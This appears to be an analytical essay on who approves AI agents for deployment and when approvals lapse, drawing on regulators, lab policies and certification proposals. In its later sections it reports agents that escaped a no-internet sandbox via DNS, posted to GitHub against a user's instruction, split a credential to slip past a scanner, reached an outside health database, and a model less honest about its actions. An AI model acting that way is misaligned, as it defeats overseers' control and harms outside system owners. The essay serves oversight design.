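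Nobody in this arrangement bears the customers' losses, which is the best reason to involve a regulator. Regulators are too slow to approve 720 releases a year, but they can set minimum conditions for a class of agents. The signed certificates that Saparning proposes would stop the issuer and the operator from denying the conditions of an approval, but they wouldn't make the issuer pay for a customer's loss.

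### What current rules require

Singapore has the most detailed guidance on agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), holds the organizations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, accountable for what the agents do. The May 2026 update draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is guidance for organizations, according to the digital ministry's launch announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026).

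IMDA's framework suggests that leaders decide what the organization may use agents for and what data the agents may access. Product teams would build, test and monitor the agents, security teams would look for weaknesses, and users would follow the rules and report faults. The organization must also decide whether the residual risk is tolerable, but the framework doesn't name the person who should make that decision.

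In one of its case studies, PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for using the application responsibly, a technology risk team advises on controls, and a separate group builds and monitors the software. Subject specialists approve each draft before anyone relies on it. The owner, adviser and builder are separate, but a drafting tool is an easy case because a person reads everything it produces.

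The guidance on agents' identities is looser. IMDA recommends giving every agent a unique identity linked to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. If the refund agent's identity is linked only to "customer operations", an investigator may have 200 people to choose from. If it is linked to another agent, the investigator still has to find a person.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, went further on 7 October 2026. Under its new guidelines, banks and insurers should keep an inventory of their AI systems that records the approved uses and the people accountable, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. The inventory is due by October 2027, and the stricter expectations on testing, monitoring and human control take effect a year later.

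MAS also expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks, but doesn't require them to create a special committee. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that an institution stays accountable for AI it buys from others. If the institution can't keep the risks of a vendor's service within its own limits, it should consider restricting, suspending or replacing the service. A bank therefore can't defend its use of a bad refund agent by pointing to the vendor's certificate. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

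Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers only high-risk systems, puts duties on the "deployer", the organization that uses an AI system under its own authority. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

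Article 26 covers supervising a system in much more detail than approving one. A bank could comply by giving a loan officer the power to overturn any of a credit agent's decisions, even if the officer couldn't switch the agent off and the bank kept no record of which manager decided to deploy it.

The US government comes closer to naming the person who accepts the risk. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) covers federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agent that decides disability claims would probably qualify. Before using high-impact AI, an agency must assess its likely effects, get a review from someone in the agency who wasn't directly involved in developing it, and obtain the signature of the person who accepts the risk.

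The memorandum lets an agency's Chief AI Officer waive the minimum safeguards for a particular system with a written justification. That officer's job also includes promoting the use of AI in the agency, which gives the officer a reason to grant waivers.

### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

The companies that develop the underlying models make a release decision before any retailer does. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and a trust that elects some of the board's members. OpenAI's leadership also makes this decision, and a board committee oversees it.

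At both companies, the people who decide whether to deploy also want the revenue from a release. They have excellent information and full power to refuse, but they may not use that power.

In September 2026, OpenAI's leadership held the authority to deploy GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October as part of ChatGPT and the company's coding product, Codex. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal interview. One day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products, OpenAI announced that it would not release the model.

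GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest about its actions than GPT-6 Astra, went ahead without asking, and sometimes tried to use external tools when that might have been unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Jain also described a trade-off. OpenAI wants a model that stays within its limits but doesn't give up whenever it meets an obstacle, which the company calls "laziness". GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. If the refund agent's login to the order database stops working, a lazy agent abandons the customer, while a persistent one might find a manager's saved password and use it to pay the refund. The retailer wants an agent that tries again in five minutes and then asks for help, but engineers may find it hard to make an agent more persistent without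 also making it more likely to use the password.

Assuming the tests were accurate, they showed that the model had become worse in these respects. They couldn't establish how much dishonesty OpenAI should accept in return for more persistence, or whether a restricted release would have been better than none, so people had to decide. Outsiders can't judge how well they decided, because press accounts give neither the scores nor the standard for release. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but that the original report didn't identify them. OpenAI may have set the standard for release in advance or after seeing the results.

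A program that blocked every model scoring lower than its predecessor on any safety test would have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but it would also block almost every other new model. If a new model is as safe as the old one and luck decides which scores higher on each of 20 independent tests, the new model has about a one-in-a-million chance of scoring higher on all 20. Somebody therefore has to decide how large a drop matters, and on which tests.

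OpenAI doesn't treat every bad result the same way. It released the earlier GPT-6 Astra even though it rates that model "critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find new weaknesses in secure systems and develop attacks on them without step-by-step human help, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

The two decisions can still be consistent. A company can restrict who gets a model's help with hacking, whereas a model that misreports its own actions is harder for every user to supervise. But the rating doesn't include that argument, so a person has to make it.

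The case shows that a developer will sometimes refuse a release that it would profit from. But the refusal followed a summer of embarrassing incidents and came less than a month after the previous model, so it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if a competitor had just overtaken it.

### People outside the organization

In one of those incidents, Rai reports, an experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system database, which OpenAI didn't own. The access would have been unauthorized even if every manager at OpenAI had approved the model's training run. Only the people who controlled the database could permit it, and only within the law that protects the patients.

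The owner of an outside system usually doesn't know that an agent is coming, so it has no chance to refuse. The operator therefore has to give the agent access only to systems whose owners have already agreed. IMDA describes a similar restriction at the drug company MSD. By default, an agent that comes with software MSD buys can work only within that vendor's product, because the vendor may not have tested it elsewhere.

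Such barriers can fail. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent running on a model other than GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to train without internet access, but it used a weakness in DNS, the system that translates web addresses, to reach a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor alerted staff after 15 minutes, but they didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later. In that time, the retailer's agent would decide about 1,040 refund requests. Whoever is on duty therefore needs the authority to stop an agent without first finding the person who approved it, and outsiders need a phone number to call.

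Customers are also third parties to the retailer's decision. The fictional bank that Cuneo and colleagues describe shows how specific a customer's consent can be. The client reviews each payment in the bank's own interface rather than in the agent's summary, and the approval covers one account, payee, amount, currency and date. If any of these changes, the client has to approve the payment again, and the agent has no login that would let it skip this step.

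The retailer can't get consent like this for everything. It could ask each customer to accept a 0.5% chance of a wrong decision, but a customer who wants $60 back will agree to almost any terms. A right to have a person reconsider a refused refund would protect that customer much better. M-25-21 similarly calls for agencies to offer people affected by high-impact AI a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

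The retailer may itself become the third party. A customer might authorize her own shopping agent to log in to her account and claim the refund. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should control such access, and compare three answers:

- Platform control: the retailer may block any automated visitor.
- User control: the customer may send any agent she likes.
- Certified delegation: the retailer must admit agents that meet a verifiable standard, and may block the rest.

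One argument against platform control is that it discourages investment. Suppose a firm spends $60,000 adapting its shopping agent to a retailer's website, and the resulting service is worth $100,000. The retailer can then threaten to block the agent unless the firm pays it half of that value. The firm would keep $50,000, which is $10,000 less than it spent. If it expects this, it won't adapt the agent, even though the service would have been worth $40,000 more than it cost.

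User control removes that threat but leaves the firm with too little reason to be careful. A $5,000 safeguard might prevent $20,000 of losses from fraud and leaked data. If only $2,000 of those losses would fall on the firm, it saves money by skipping the safeguard. Certification addresses this by making the safeguard a condition of access.

Zhang and Xu derive these effects from a mathematical model, and they describe their simulations as illustrations, not estimates of any real dispute. Their preferred answer also varies, with platform control doing better where the risks to other people are large, as on a social network where an agent could read friends' private messages. In every case, the customer can give the agent only the permissions she already has. Her agent may claim her refund for her, but it may not look at her neighbor's orders, because she may not either.

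### Agents that delegate to other agents

The same limit applies inside a company. IMDA recommends that nobody give an agent more permission than they have themselves. By default, an agent's authority should be narrow, expire after a set time or session, and not be transferable to another agent. If a clerk can approve refunds of up to $200, an agent working for that clerk can't approve $500, and neither can a second agent that the first one creates. Each set of permissions has to fit inside the one before it:

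sub-agent's permissions ⊆ agent's permissions ⊆ clerk's permissions

This is necessary but not enough, because an agent can copy a spending limit. Suppose the refund agent may pay out $10,000 a day and creates five helpers with the same limit. No helper has more authority than the original, but the five together can pay out another $50,000 a day. All six agents should draw on a single $10,000 budget, which the payment system has to track.

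An agent can also exceed its authority by asking a more powerful one for help. If the refund agent can pay at most $100, it might ask the finance agent, which can pay $5,000, to handle a $900 claim. A check of only the finance agent's permissions would approve the payment. Computer scientists call this the "confused deputy" problem. The payment system can prevent it by checking the permissions of whoever started the request, which requires a record of every handover. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems don't work well for agents that create other agents or act for several people at once.

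Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, has a stricter arrangement for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the rules for expense claims and the largest total it may transfer. Special hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The hardware also does the calculations involving salaries and bank details separately, so the agent never sees them. Anyone who tricks the agent gets at most what the director allowed that month. But if the director sets the transfer limit too high, the hardware will still enforce that limit.

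One agent can usefully check another's work, and IMDA suggests this as one way to monitor agents. The check helps less if both agents make the same mistakes. If the refund agent makes 50 wrong decisions a day and a checking agent catches 90% of them, five remain. If both run on the same language model and misread the refund policy in the same way, the checker might catch only 20%, leaving 40.

Approving a deployment means accepting a risk on the company's behalf. A checking agent can't do this, because it has no money or job to lose and nobody can sue it. It can apply a limit that the head of customer operations has signed, as an automatic gate does. Cuneo and colleagues rule out an agent expanding its own privileges, even at the highest level of independence they describe. If an agent could approve another with wider powers, it could get around this rule by creating such an agent and giving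 it the job.

Someone also has to decide what happens when agents' goals conflict. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer support agent offers refunds to resolve complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Both work as designed. A third agent could resolve the conflict, but the retailer would first have to specify how much a satisfied customer is worth compared with the money lost to a refund, and the head of customer operations should make that decision.

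### When approval becomes a rubber stamp

All of this relies on human approvers, and there is strong evidence that they often stop paying attention. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists who graded breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%. The study deliberately included far more errors than a good system would make, but that is only partly reassuring, since people probably check even less when errors are rare.

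A high volume of alerts makes this problem worse. A review by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that clinicians dismissed between 49% and 96% of the drug safety alerts from their prescribing software. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so dismissing them was often right, but the habit makes it easy to dismiss important ones too.

A signature may then mean very little. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna signed off on more than 300,000 denied claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each after software had flagged it. Cigna defended the process as a faster way to handle routine claims. Every denial had a qualified, named person behind it, as many accountability rules require, even though patients would not consider 1.2 seconds long enough for a review.

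The same could happen to whoever approves releases at the retailer. If each of its 720 releases a year came with a package that took an hour to read, the head of customer operations would need 18 working weeks to read them all, and in practice would skim. The best remedy is to ask for fewer approvals. If a signed rule covered nine-tenths of the releases, one person could properly read the packages for the remaining 72, or six a month.

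Dayos, a business software company, applied this idea to its internal IT requests. It rated each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. An agent now handles about 60% of requests alone, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

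The case study, which IMDA published, reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rates. Dayos's rating of password resets as fully reversible is also doubtful. If an impostor persuades the agent to reset an employee's password, changing it back won't recover any files the impostor has copied.

Companies can also make each approval easier to judge. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files freely but needs permission to change them. When it proposes a complicated command, it explains the effects in plain language, including whether the original data will change. If a command looks suspicious, the user has to approve it even if they have approved similar ones before. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that reviewers write down a reason before they approve or reject. If the system can't reach a reviewer, it should refuse the action by default.

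To detect rubber-stamping, IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long each review takes. A very low rejection rate may mean that nobody is reading, or that the agent is good. A clerk who spends a minute on each draft reads 480 in an eight-hour shift. If the refund agent is wrong 0.5% of the time, those drafts contain 2.4 errors on average, and about one shift in eleven will contain none, so the retailer can conclude very little from a single day without a rejection. Ten shifts should contain about 24 errors, and a clerk who has rejected nothing by then almost certainly isn't reading.

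The retailer can get a clearer answer by planting errors, as airports do when they add fake weapons to the images baggage screeners examine. It could add 20 wrong drafts to each clerk's work every week and intercept them before any money moves. Reviewing them would take 20 minutes. A clerk who catches 19 of them is doing the job. If most clerks catch only eight, the retailer should reduce their workload before blaming them.

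It can test the head of customer operations in the same way. If this manager has approved 200 releases in a row, the earlier tests may have caught every problem, or the manager may have stopped opening the packages. A dummy release with an obvious defect, such as a payment tool with no daily limit, would show whether the manager still checks them.

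## How long an authorization lasts when the agent changes

A manager who approves an agent after carefully reading its release package is approving the version that was tested. Three months later, the refund agent may have the same name but a different language model, new instructions and an extra tool. The retailer then has to decide whether the old approval still covers it.

### What can change after the test

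A readiness score describes one combination of model, instructions, tools, data and permissions. If each of the five has a 10% chance of changing in any month, then after six months there is about a 4% chance that the agent in service is the one the retailer tested.

Small settings can matter as much as the model. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent that checked new customers for a Vietnamese bank. In a trial alongside the bank's normal process, it missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because one rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

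An agent's permissions tend to grow without anyone deciding that they should. A developer connects the agent to another system to solve an urgent problem, and nobody removes the access afterwards. Kovalsky calls this "authority drift" in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*. Kovalsky works for a company that sells security software, but the attack cited as an example did happen. In August 2025, attackers stole the access tokens of Drift, an AI sales agent, and used them to take data from more than 700 organizations.

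An agent's accuracy can also fall when nobody has changed the agent. The permissive refund agent from the earlier example decides 97% of claims correctly when 5% are fraudulent. If fraudsters discover the shop and 15% of claims become fraudulent, its accuracy falls to 93%.

### Which changes should void an approval

The best test of whether a change voids the approval is whether it undermines the evidence or the decision behind the approval. The retailer should not need a new approval to fix a spelling mistake, but an approval that survived every change would soon be meaningless.

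| Change | What should happen to the approval |
|---|---|
| Engineers correct a spelling mistake in the greeting | It stands, once the automatic tests pass |
| The retailer cuts the limit from $100 to $50 per refund | It stands, because the agent can do less |
| The vendor replaces the language model | It lapses until the retailer repeats the tests of the agent's decisions |
| The retailer shortens the return period from 30 days to 14 | It lapses for requests that depend on the period |
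| Engineers add a tool that changes bank details | It doesn't cover the tool, which needs a new decision |
| The retailer raises the limit from $100 to $500 | It covers only the old limit |
| The share of fraudulent claims triples | Someone reviews it, although the agent is the same |

Cuneo and colleagues propose a similar rule. A change in behavior, cost, legal duties, data, models, tools, dependencies, scale or authority triggers a reassessment of whatever it affects. Staff may narrow or suspend the agent's work as a protective measure, but expanding it requires a new decision.

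Their fictional bank shows how limited a reassessment can be. If the bank's assistant starts reading bills from a new source, the bank has to check the source's reliability, its privacy and whether someone could hide malicious instructions in a bill. It can reuse its evidence about payment approval if payments still work the same way. If the cost of each resolved request rises, the bank reviews the budget again, but not necessarily the assistant's authority to make payments.

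This is a good reason to enforce limits outside the language model. If the payment system blocks refunds above $100, the limit still works after the model changes, whereas the retailer has to retest a limit written only in the agent's instructions with every new model.

### The Trust Certificate

Tuan and Sanyal want software to detect most of these changes. They start by defining an Agent Operational Envelope with five parts, ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩. For the refund agent, these might be:

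- Π, permissions: it may read orders and issue refunds, but not change bank details.
- Σ, domain scope: it may reason about returns and refunds.
- Φ, safety properties: it never sends a refund to an account other than the one that paid.
- Γ, governance constraints: it follows consumer law.
- Λ, autonomy level: it acts within its limits and asks for help when it is unsure.

The last part has four levels, from L0 (the agent only suggests) to L3 (it works alone within the envelope and reports afterwards). Higher levels require more tests and a higher pass mark. The level numbers don't match those in *AI-GRACE*, where an agent that issues refunds within limits is at level 3. The same agent would be at L2 here if it asks for help when unsure.

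The tests come from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts, rules and measurements. Each rule produces at least one case where the agent should apply it and one where the agent should spot a violation. A rule with a numerical threshold also produces cases just above and below it. If a person must approve refunds above $500, the retailer would test claims for $499 and $501. Each business measurement produces a test of whether the agent calculates and interprets it correctly. Each permitted action produces attacks, such as a customer pretending to be a manager.

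The resulting Trust Certificate contains the envelope, the tests, the results, a verdict, a date and a digital signature. An agent that passes at least 95% of the tests is approved, one that passes 80% to 95% needs a person's approval, and one below 80% can't go into production. The signature covers the exact code, the model version and the ontology version, so a change to any of them voids the certificate. The certificate also expires when it reaches a fixed age.

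Including the ontology is clever because the certificate then lapses when someone updates the ontology, even if the agent's own files are unchanged. The retailer might make such an update after a court reinterprets refund law, but someone still has to notice the ruling. If all thirty of the retailer's agents share one ontology, an update voids all thirty certificates, and the retailer must either stop every agent or run them uncertified until the tests finish.

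The verdict can also conflict with the envelope. The envelope's safety properties must hold every time the agent runs, yet an agent can be approved after failing 5% of its tests. If those failures include a refund to a stranger's account, the agent still gets a valid certificate even though it has already violated the envelope.

The reported study tested how well the method generates tests, not whether certificates work. It compared four ways to generate tests across fintech, banking, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam. The researchers generated 1,800 tests and checked them against 125 legal requirements. Tests based on the ontology covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for tests based on invented customer types. The ontology's lead over two simpler methods, a plain prompt and a prompt with extracts from the same ontology, was not statistically significant.

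The researchers also planted 25 faults in agents. The ontology-based tests exposed 40% of them, the lowest share of the four methods. When two other models wrote the tests, the shares were 51% and 56%.

The system isn't ready to issue certificates by its own standard. A valid certificate requires tests that cover 95% of the applicable rules, and the study's tests covered about half that. No agent in the study reached the pass mark for approval. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that they haven't calibrated the pass marks against real incidents. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform, and the same person designed both the ontology and the checklist used to judge it.

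### Expiry and revocation

Saparning is less strict about small changes. A deployment can lose its AI Deployment Authorisation certificate before the expiry date for four reasons:

- A serious incident occurs.
- The evidence turns out to be wrong or incomplete.
- The system changes beyond its approved scope.
- A regulator changes the thresholds.

The third rule lets engineers correct a spelling mistake without a new certificate, but someone has to decide whether a change is "beyond scope". Saparning also wants authorization to be suspended automatically when updates, shifting data or incidents push a score below its threshold. Insurers, regulators and infrastructure operators could each end an authorization, and a public log would show its current status.

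The proposal doesn't specify how long a certificate should last or what happens if an insurer withdraws approval from a hospital system that doctors are using. Withdrawal would limit the insurer's losses but leave patients to suffer the effects of the interruption.

How soon a revocation takes effect also depends on how often other systems check the log. If the retailer's payment system checks once a day, a revoked refund agent could decide another 10,000 requests, compared with about seven if the system checks every minute.

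### Continuous authorization in US agencies

US agencies have tried to replace fixed approval periods with constant monitoring. The Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022), a memorandum to senior officials, says the department focused on getting systems authorized and monitored them too little afterwards. ATARC's *Continuous Authorization to Operate (cATO) Implementation Playbook* (2025) treats cATO as another name for NIST's "ongoing authorization".

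A defense system can get an approval that has no expiry date and lasts as long as the system maintains the required security. To qualify, its security controls must feed a live dashboard, its staff must be able to respond to attacks in real time or close to it, and its developers must use an approved way of building software. The authorizing official and a component's security chief then present the case to the department's Chief Information Security Officer, who decides.

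NIST's rules, quoted in Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization*, replace an authorization's termination date with a set frequency of review, but an official still has to accept the risk.

A system can lose its continuous status because monitoring or an outside assessment finds poor security, because the department becomes less willing to accept risk, or because careless practice leads to an incident. The memorandum doesn't name the official who revokes the status. A system can lose the status temporarily and keep its ordinary authorization, so officials can penalize poor monitoring without shutting down a system that people need.

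Continuous authorization also changes what the official approves. According to the Department of Defense's *cATO Evaluation Criteria*, assessors continually examine an organization's processes, its teams' skills and its development platform. The organization may then deploy new components that stay within agreed risk limits. The retailer could similarly approve how its engineers test and release updates, instead of approving each update.

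Live monitoring works best for problems that a dashboard can show, such as a disabled login check. A dashboard won't show that the refund agent has started to misread a new returns policy, so staff have to keep checking a sample of its decisions. Bill English, an information chief at a US inspector general's office, makes a similar case for combining methods in MeriTalk's *GSA OIG’s English Calls for Continuous AI Risk Management Across Government*. He wants agencies to keep their annual assessments but not rely on them alone, because AI systems change within weeks.

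### Three grants for the refund agent

The retailer can also limit the damage a change can do by granting authority in steps. Cuneo and colleagues call their five levels of permission Risk-Aligned Independence Levels. Because the levels describe permission rather than capability, a better test score doesn't move an agent up. The risk can also grow while the level stays the same. An agent that may issue refunds of up to $100 is at level 3, and so is one with a $5,000 limit.

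The three grants might look like this, with thresholds that the retailer would adjust to its own costs:

| | Read orders | Draft refunds | Issue refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence level | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Evidence needed | Testers fail in 300 attempts to make it open another customer's order | It decides 97% of recent requests correctly, and clerks catch 18 of 20 planted errors | Staff find no more than three errors in 3,000 drafts, and the payment system enforces every limit |
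| Limit | The current customer's orders, without card numbers | 480 drafts per clerk per shift, with no access to the payment tool | $100 per refund, and 1,000 requests and $50,000 in total per day |
| Expiry | One year | Six months | 90 days |
| Withdrawn if | It shows a customer someone else's data | Clerks catch fewer than 15 of 20 planted errors | It pays a wrong account once, or staff find four errors in a week's sample of 700 |

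The evidence needed for the third grant depends on the costs used earlier. Having clerks read 10,000 drafts a day costs about $4,170, and correcting an error costs $2 in a draft but $150 after payment. Letting the agent pay is therefore cheaper only if it makes fewer than about 28 errors in 10,000 requests, or 0.28%. With three errors in 3,000 drafts, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 0.26%, just below that threshold.

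An expiry date limits the damage from a change that nobody notices. Suppose a review costs C, hidden changes happen at a rate of r per day, and each one costs L per day until a review finds it. With T days between reviews, a hidden change lasts T/2 days on average, so the total daily cost is:

C/T + r·L·T/2

The cheapest interval between reviews is T = √(2C/(r·L)), where C is the cost of a review, r is how often the agent's error rate jumps, and L is the daily loss until the jump is caught. Suppose the error rate rises from 0.1% to 1% about once a year. At 1,000 requests a day, the nine extra errors cost $1,350 a day. If a review of 3,000 decisions costs $1,250, the retailer should do one every 26 days. If regular sampling catches nine out of ten such changes almost immediately, the interval grows to 82 days, close to the 90 days in the table.

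The weekly sample is large enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 0.1% to 1%. In the first week, such a rise would trigger a withdrawal about 92% of the time, while a steady rate of 0.1% would trigger one less than 1% of the time.

When the retailer withdraws the third grant, the agent can go back to drafting, provided the problem doesn't affect its drafts too. Clerks then have to review another 1,000 drafts a day, which takes about 17 hours of work. A retailer that has already dismissed those clerks will find it hard to withdraw the grant, even if its rules require it.

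The US Army is expanding its agents' authority in a similar way. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said in October 2026 that his staff watch what agents do, retrain them and gradually let them do more on their own (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026). People still check all of the agents' work. Cuneo and colleagues caution that an absence of incidents supports extending an agent's authority only if the organization would have detected incidents had they occurred.

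### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew an agent's authority and later returned part of it. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI let some employees use it under monitoring, but it misbehaved in ways the company's tests had missed.

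In one case, an AI agent was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit work on GitHub, a public site. The agent spent an hour finding a weakness in the barrier that was supposed to keep it off the internet, then submitted its work on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the barrier blocked them.

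In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together when it needed them. A monitor that checks each action separately can miss this, because every step may look acceptable.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited internal access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

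This is roughly the procedure that Cuneo and colleagues recommend, with a quick restriction followed by a separate decision to expand access again. Outsiders will find the evidence for the second decision hard to judge, because OpenAI didn't publish the number of replays or the share of bad actions that the safeguards caught. OpenAI also applies the label "low severity" generously. In one case with that label, the model issued a command to shut down every process it could on the machine it was using, and the command did no damage only because it timed out.

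### Whether reauthorization costs too much

The usual objection to these reviews is that they are slow and teach people to fill in forms. The Department of War, the new name for the Defense Department, says its old risk framework relied too heavily on "static checklists and manual processes". MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* adds that the framework had become known for bureaucracy and slow delivery. Officials were introducing its replacement when they criticized it, so they had a reason to be harsh. Even so, anyone who has to approve 720 releases a year will probably stop reading them.

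The retailer can answer this objection by matching the effort to the size of the change. FedRAMP, the US program that assesses cloud services for federal agencies, now does this. NIST defines a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system", as FedRAMP quotes it. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes into four groups:

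| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Ordinary software patches | Send no notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing agency data to new services | Notify customers within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that uses agency data in a new way | Notify customers at least 30 business days before starting, and again at later stages |
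| Change of certification class | Moving to a different class of certification | Get a new assessment |

Suppose 600 of the retailer's 720 releases are routine and need only automatic tests, 100 need an hour of someone's time and 20 need two full days. The total is 420 hours a year, compared with 5,760 if every release took a day.

The retailer shouldn't copy FedRAMP's categories exactly, because they concern security and privacy. Adding a model may hardly affect where data goes, but it could greatly change which refunds the agent approves. If the vendor waited 10 business days to tell the retailer about a new model, the agent could have used it on about 140,000 requests by then.

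The scheme also gives providers a reason to call a large change small, as Boeing did when it presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system. FedRAMP therefore requires them to keep records of how they classified each change and to name in their notices the person who approved it. FedRAMP can also require a provider under a corrective plan to ask for approval in advance.

Small changes can add up to a large one. If each routine update is allowed to lower the refund agent's success rate by 0.1 percentage points, 20 updates could take it from 98% to 96% without triggering a review. The retailer should compare each new version with the last one a person approved, not the version it replaces.
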